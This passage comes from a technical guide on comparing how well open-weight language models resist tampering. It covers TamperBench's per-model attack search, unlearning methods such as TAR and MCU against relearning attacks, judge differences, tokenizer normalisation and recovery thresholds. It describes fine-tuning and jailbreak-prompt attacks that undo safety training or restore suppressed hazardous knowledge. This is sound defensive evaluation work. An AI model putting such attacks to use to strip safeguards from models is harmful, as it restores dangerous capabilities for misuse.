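| 20 passes, Representation Noising | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
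| 20 passes, BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, Representation Noising | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

Under both attacks, Representation Noising looks better with the first seed, and BECON looks better with each of the other two. BECON's average is better under the first attack, and the averages are nearly equal under the second. But an attacker can run the attack three times and keep the most harmful model, so the highest score matters more than the average. BECON is better by that standard under both attacks.

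### A separate search for each model

Scores from one fixed attack aren't comparable across models, because settings that work well on one model may work poorly on another. Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to search for good settings separately for each model and attack. They tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses.

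Two of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless book text, with and without LoRA, to imitate accidental damage. Two more fine-tuned it on harmful questions and answers, again with and without LoRA. Another used a French translation of that harmful data, and three combined the data with different jailbreak prompts. The last changed the embeddings but not the weights.

For each model and fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the number of steps and the prompt format. The researchers reported the most harmful trial that stayed within their 10% limit on lost capability. Searching settings for the embedding attack would have taken too much compute, so its mild results on the larger models may be partly due to poor settings.

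After the search, undefended models of 7 or 8 billion parameters had similar average harmfulness across the malicious attacks, between 0.82 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the jailbreak-prompt attacks was the most effective on 14 of the 21 models, averaging 0.84, but plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82. Post-trained Qwen3 models were usually slightly less harmful after tampering than versions with only pretraining. Llama 3 models showed the opposite pattern, so the study doesn't support a general rule about post-training.

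Hossain and colleagues also built seven defenses into three models themselves, and most of these failed too. Weakening the attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data, could make a defense look excellent. When they tuned a defense called Booster against this weak attack, it cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. But under the full LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of Booster they tested.

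This kind of search is the best available way to correct for differences in attack settings, but its results are still noisy. The highest of 40 scores is likely to be somewhat too high, so a tester should rerun the settings that produced it with new seeds. The capability check used 560 questions. For a model that gets 45% of them right, the standard error is about 2 points and the permitted loss is 4.5 points, so some trials can pass or fail the check by chance.

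Developers rarely publish tampering tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the technical reports for most leading open models include none. It identifies only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Comparing models therefore often means combining results from different teams, which creates further problems.

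### Different starting levels

A model that starts with lower accuracy has more room to improve, so comparing gains can be misleading. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* when they tested a method called MCU. They had found that relearning quickly reverses changes along the directions in which a model's activations vary most, so MCU concentrates unlearning on the other directions.

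One study added MCU to an existing unlearning method on Llama-3.1-8B, then attacked the model by retraining it on four fifths of the forgotten cybersecurity material and tested it on the rest. In the main comparison, the versions with and without MCU had different accuracies before the attack. For a second comparison, the researchers saved a copy of each model after every pass of unlearning, attacked all the copies, and compared two that had nearly the same accuracy beforehand.

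| Comparison and method | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched, without MCU | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| Unmatched, with MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |
| Matched, without MCU | 23.6% | 38.9% | 15.3 |
| Matched, with MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% | 8.7 |

MCU appears to reduce the gain by 11.3 points in the first comparison, but part of that is due to the higher starting accuracy. With matched starting accuracy, the reduction is 6.6 points, so MCU still looks better. A matched comparison on hazardous biology also favored MCU, with accuracy after relearning of 25.4% compared with 29.6%.

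Models matched on starting accuracy can still differ in other ways. The matched MCU model had gone through 208 steps of unlearning and the other only 96, and longer suppression can itself slow relearning. Both models also started near 25%, which is chance on these questions, and two models at chance can retain very different amounts of knowledge. The test is also small, since one fifth of the material covers only about 41 questions.

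### Damaged models

The damage that TAR does to a model can look like resistance in TamperBench too. The released TAR model's worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Part of the loss came from answers that did not give the required letter, but when Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the full answers, the score rose only to 0.24. Qi and colleagues found that a TAR model's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 74.4% to 4.8%.

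TamperBench's 10% limit doesn't exclude a model that suppression has already damaged, because it only counts losses after suppression. A TAR model could fall from 0.18 to about 0.16 and still pass, although guessing would score about 0.10. Measuring the loss from the original model's score, before suppression, corrects this. The TAR model would then already fail at release, and an attack on it would count as a success only if it also brought its score back within the limit.

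Testers should also check harmless subjects close to the suppressed one, because a broad test could miss damage limited to one subject. Qi and colleagues asked TAR models 100 basic questions such as "What is microbiology?", and the corrected version often gave garbled answers. Even thorough capability tests would not show how much ordinary training a damaged model would need to become useful again, or whether its resistance would survive that training.

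### Tokenizers, sizes and architectures

Models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models read the same million characters, and the first divides them into 250,000 tokens while the second divides them into 312,500. If the unwanted behavior returns in both models at the end of the text, the second seems 25% more resistant when resistance is measured in tokens. Measuring it in characters removes this difference.

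Prediction error needs the same correction:

bits per character = (average loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of characters)

Two models can predict a text equally well but have different losses per token because their tokenizers split it differently. If the first model's loss is 2.0 per token and the second's is 1.6, but the second splits the text into more tokens, the total loss can be 500,000 for both, or about 0.72 bits per character. Measuring loss per character makes the two models' losses comparable, but it doesn't correct for other effects of the tokenizer, such as how easily a model learns to answer with a single letter.

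A model's size affects both how much compute an attack takes and how good the model's answers are. Full fine-tuning takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so training on the same number of tokens takes eight times as much compute for an 8-billion-parameter model as for one with 1 billion. Small models can also seem safer because they are less competent. After tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harmfulness of 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, but they refused almost equally often, at 12% and 10%. The smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and convincing. Reporting refusals and answer quality separately shows whether a model is refusing more or just answering less well.

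Architecture and training history are harder to correct for. Xiao and colleagues applied the same unlearning methods to three models and measured how much their accuracy on cybersecurity questions rose after relearning.

| Model | Without MCU | With MCU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 4.0 | 1.9 |

Gemma without MCU gained less than Llama or Qwen with it. If one team had tested the first method on Gemma and another had tested MCU on Llama, MCU would have looked worse. Within each model, however, MCU reduced the gain. It also did so on the two other subjects, although the starting points there were not matched.

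The best way to compare methods is to apply each one to the same set of base models. The ranking may still differ between models. In the hint-following experiment by He and colleagues, plain fine-tuning outlasted PEARL on Qwen3-4B but not on GPT-OSS-20B.

This approach doesn't help compare two finished models from different developers. The cost ratio can adjust for differences in how fast the models learn, but it requires suitable reference models, which rarely exist. Activation measures don't make the models comparable either, because activation scales differ between models.

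### Different judges

TamperBench can score harmfulness with either GPT-4o-mini, which follows a written rubric, or a smaller Gemma model trained to reproduce the rubric's scores. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.76 with Gemma. A version with a defense called CRL scored 0.85 and 0.70, respectively. The defense therefore made a small difference with the Gemma judge and none with GPT-4o-mini, although the study's main patterns held with both.

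The simplest correction is to save every response and have one judge grade them all. If that is impossible, people can label a sample from each model to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR, the shares of real successes and of failures that it counts as successes. For a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, rearranging the earlier formula for the reported rate gives a corrected success rate of

(reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

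Small samples make this estimate noisy, and it doesn't apply to scores on a continuous scale. Fine-tuning can also change a model's writing style, which can change the judge's error rates, so people would have to label new samples after each attack.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

Rosati and colleagues counted a model as restored at 60% accuracy, but the unsuppressed model scored only 48.2% before training. A suppressed model therefore had to regain what it had lost and then learn more to count as restored. At the lowest learning rate, the RMU model reached 55.8%, which beat the unsuppressed model's score but fell short of the threshold.

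A relative threshold uses the share of the lost accuracy that a model regains:

share regained = (current − suppressed) / (original − suppressed)

TAR had lowered accuracy to 29.0%, so the model would have regained half of its lost accuracy at 38.6%. A threshold set this way measures how much of the suppression an attack has undone. An absolute threshold is more useful for judging danger, because a model with 60% accuracy on hazardous questions is about as dangerous whatever it scored originally.

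The relative measure is unreliable when suppression has removed very little. Sampling error on 255 questions is typically about 3 points, so a model that lost only 2 points could appear to have regained everything or nothing. Publishing the full curve lets readers apply either kind of threshold, but someone still has to decide how much recovery matters.

### A worked example

The table shows how a tester might report results for two hypothetical models from different families, X with 8 billion parameters and Y with 4 billion. The tester tried 40 combinations of settings on each model, with up to 1,000 training steps, then ran the best combination with five new seeds. Each step uses 40,000 characters of text, which is 10,000 tokens for X and 12,500 for Y. The tester ran a search of the same size on the reference models, which come from the same families but were never trained on the hazardous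 material.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Best learning rate found | middle of the range searched | highest rate searched |
| Hazardous accuracy, original and suppressed | 65%, 27% | 55%, 26% |
| Median accuracy after 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 steps | 34%, 42%, 52%, 60%, 63% | 28%, 31%, 35%, 43%, 48% |
| Steps to reach 45%, by seed | 120, 130, 140, 150, 180 | 450, 520, 610, two above 1,000 |
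| Median steps to regain half the loss | 150 | 390 |
| Unrecovered runs at 45% | none | two, ending at 38% and 41% |
| Compute to reach 45%, median run | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ operations | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations |
| General capability: original, suppressed, after attack | 60%, 59%, 58% | 50%, 46%, 46% |
| Reference model, median steps to 45% | more than 1,000 | 700 |

With the settings found, X clearly reaches 45% sooner than Y, since X's slowest run got there well before Y's fastest. If the models were equally durable, all five runs of one would outlast all five runs of the other only once in 126 times. How much more durable Y looks depends on the unit and the threshold. Y's median is 4.4 times X's in steps to 45%, 2.7 times in compute, and 2.6 times in steps to regain half the loss.

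However, the best learning rate for Y was the highest one tried, so a higher rate might restore the behavior faster. The tester should test higher rates on both Y and its reference model before concluding that the behavior is harder to restore in Y.

Models can also be compared by dividing the number of steps each took to recover the behavior by the number its reference model took. X took 140 steps, and its reference model had still not recovered the behavior after 1,000, so X's ratio is below 0.14. Y took 610 steps and its reference model took 700, a ratio of about 0.87. In these tests, X therefore kept a much larger head start over its reference model than Y did.

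The results don't show that Y's suppression method is better than X's, because the base models differ and suppression lowered Y's general capability by 8% but X's by less than 2%. To compare the methods, the tester would have to apply both to each base model and match the resulting models on hazardous accuracy and general capability before attacking them.
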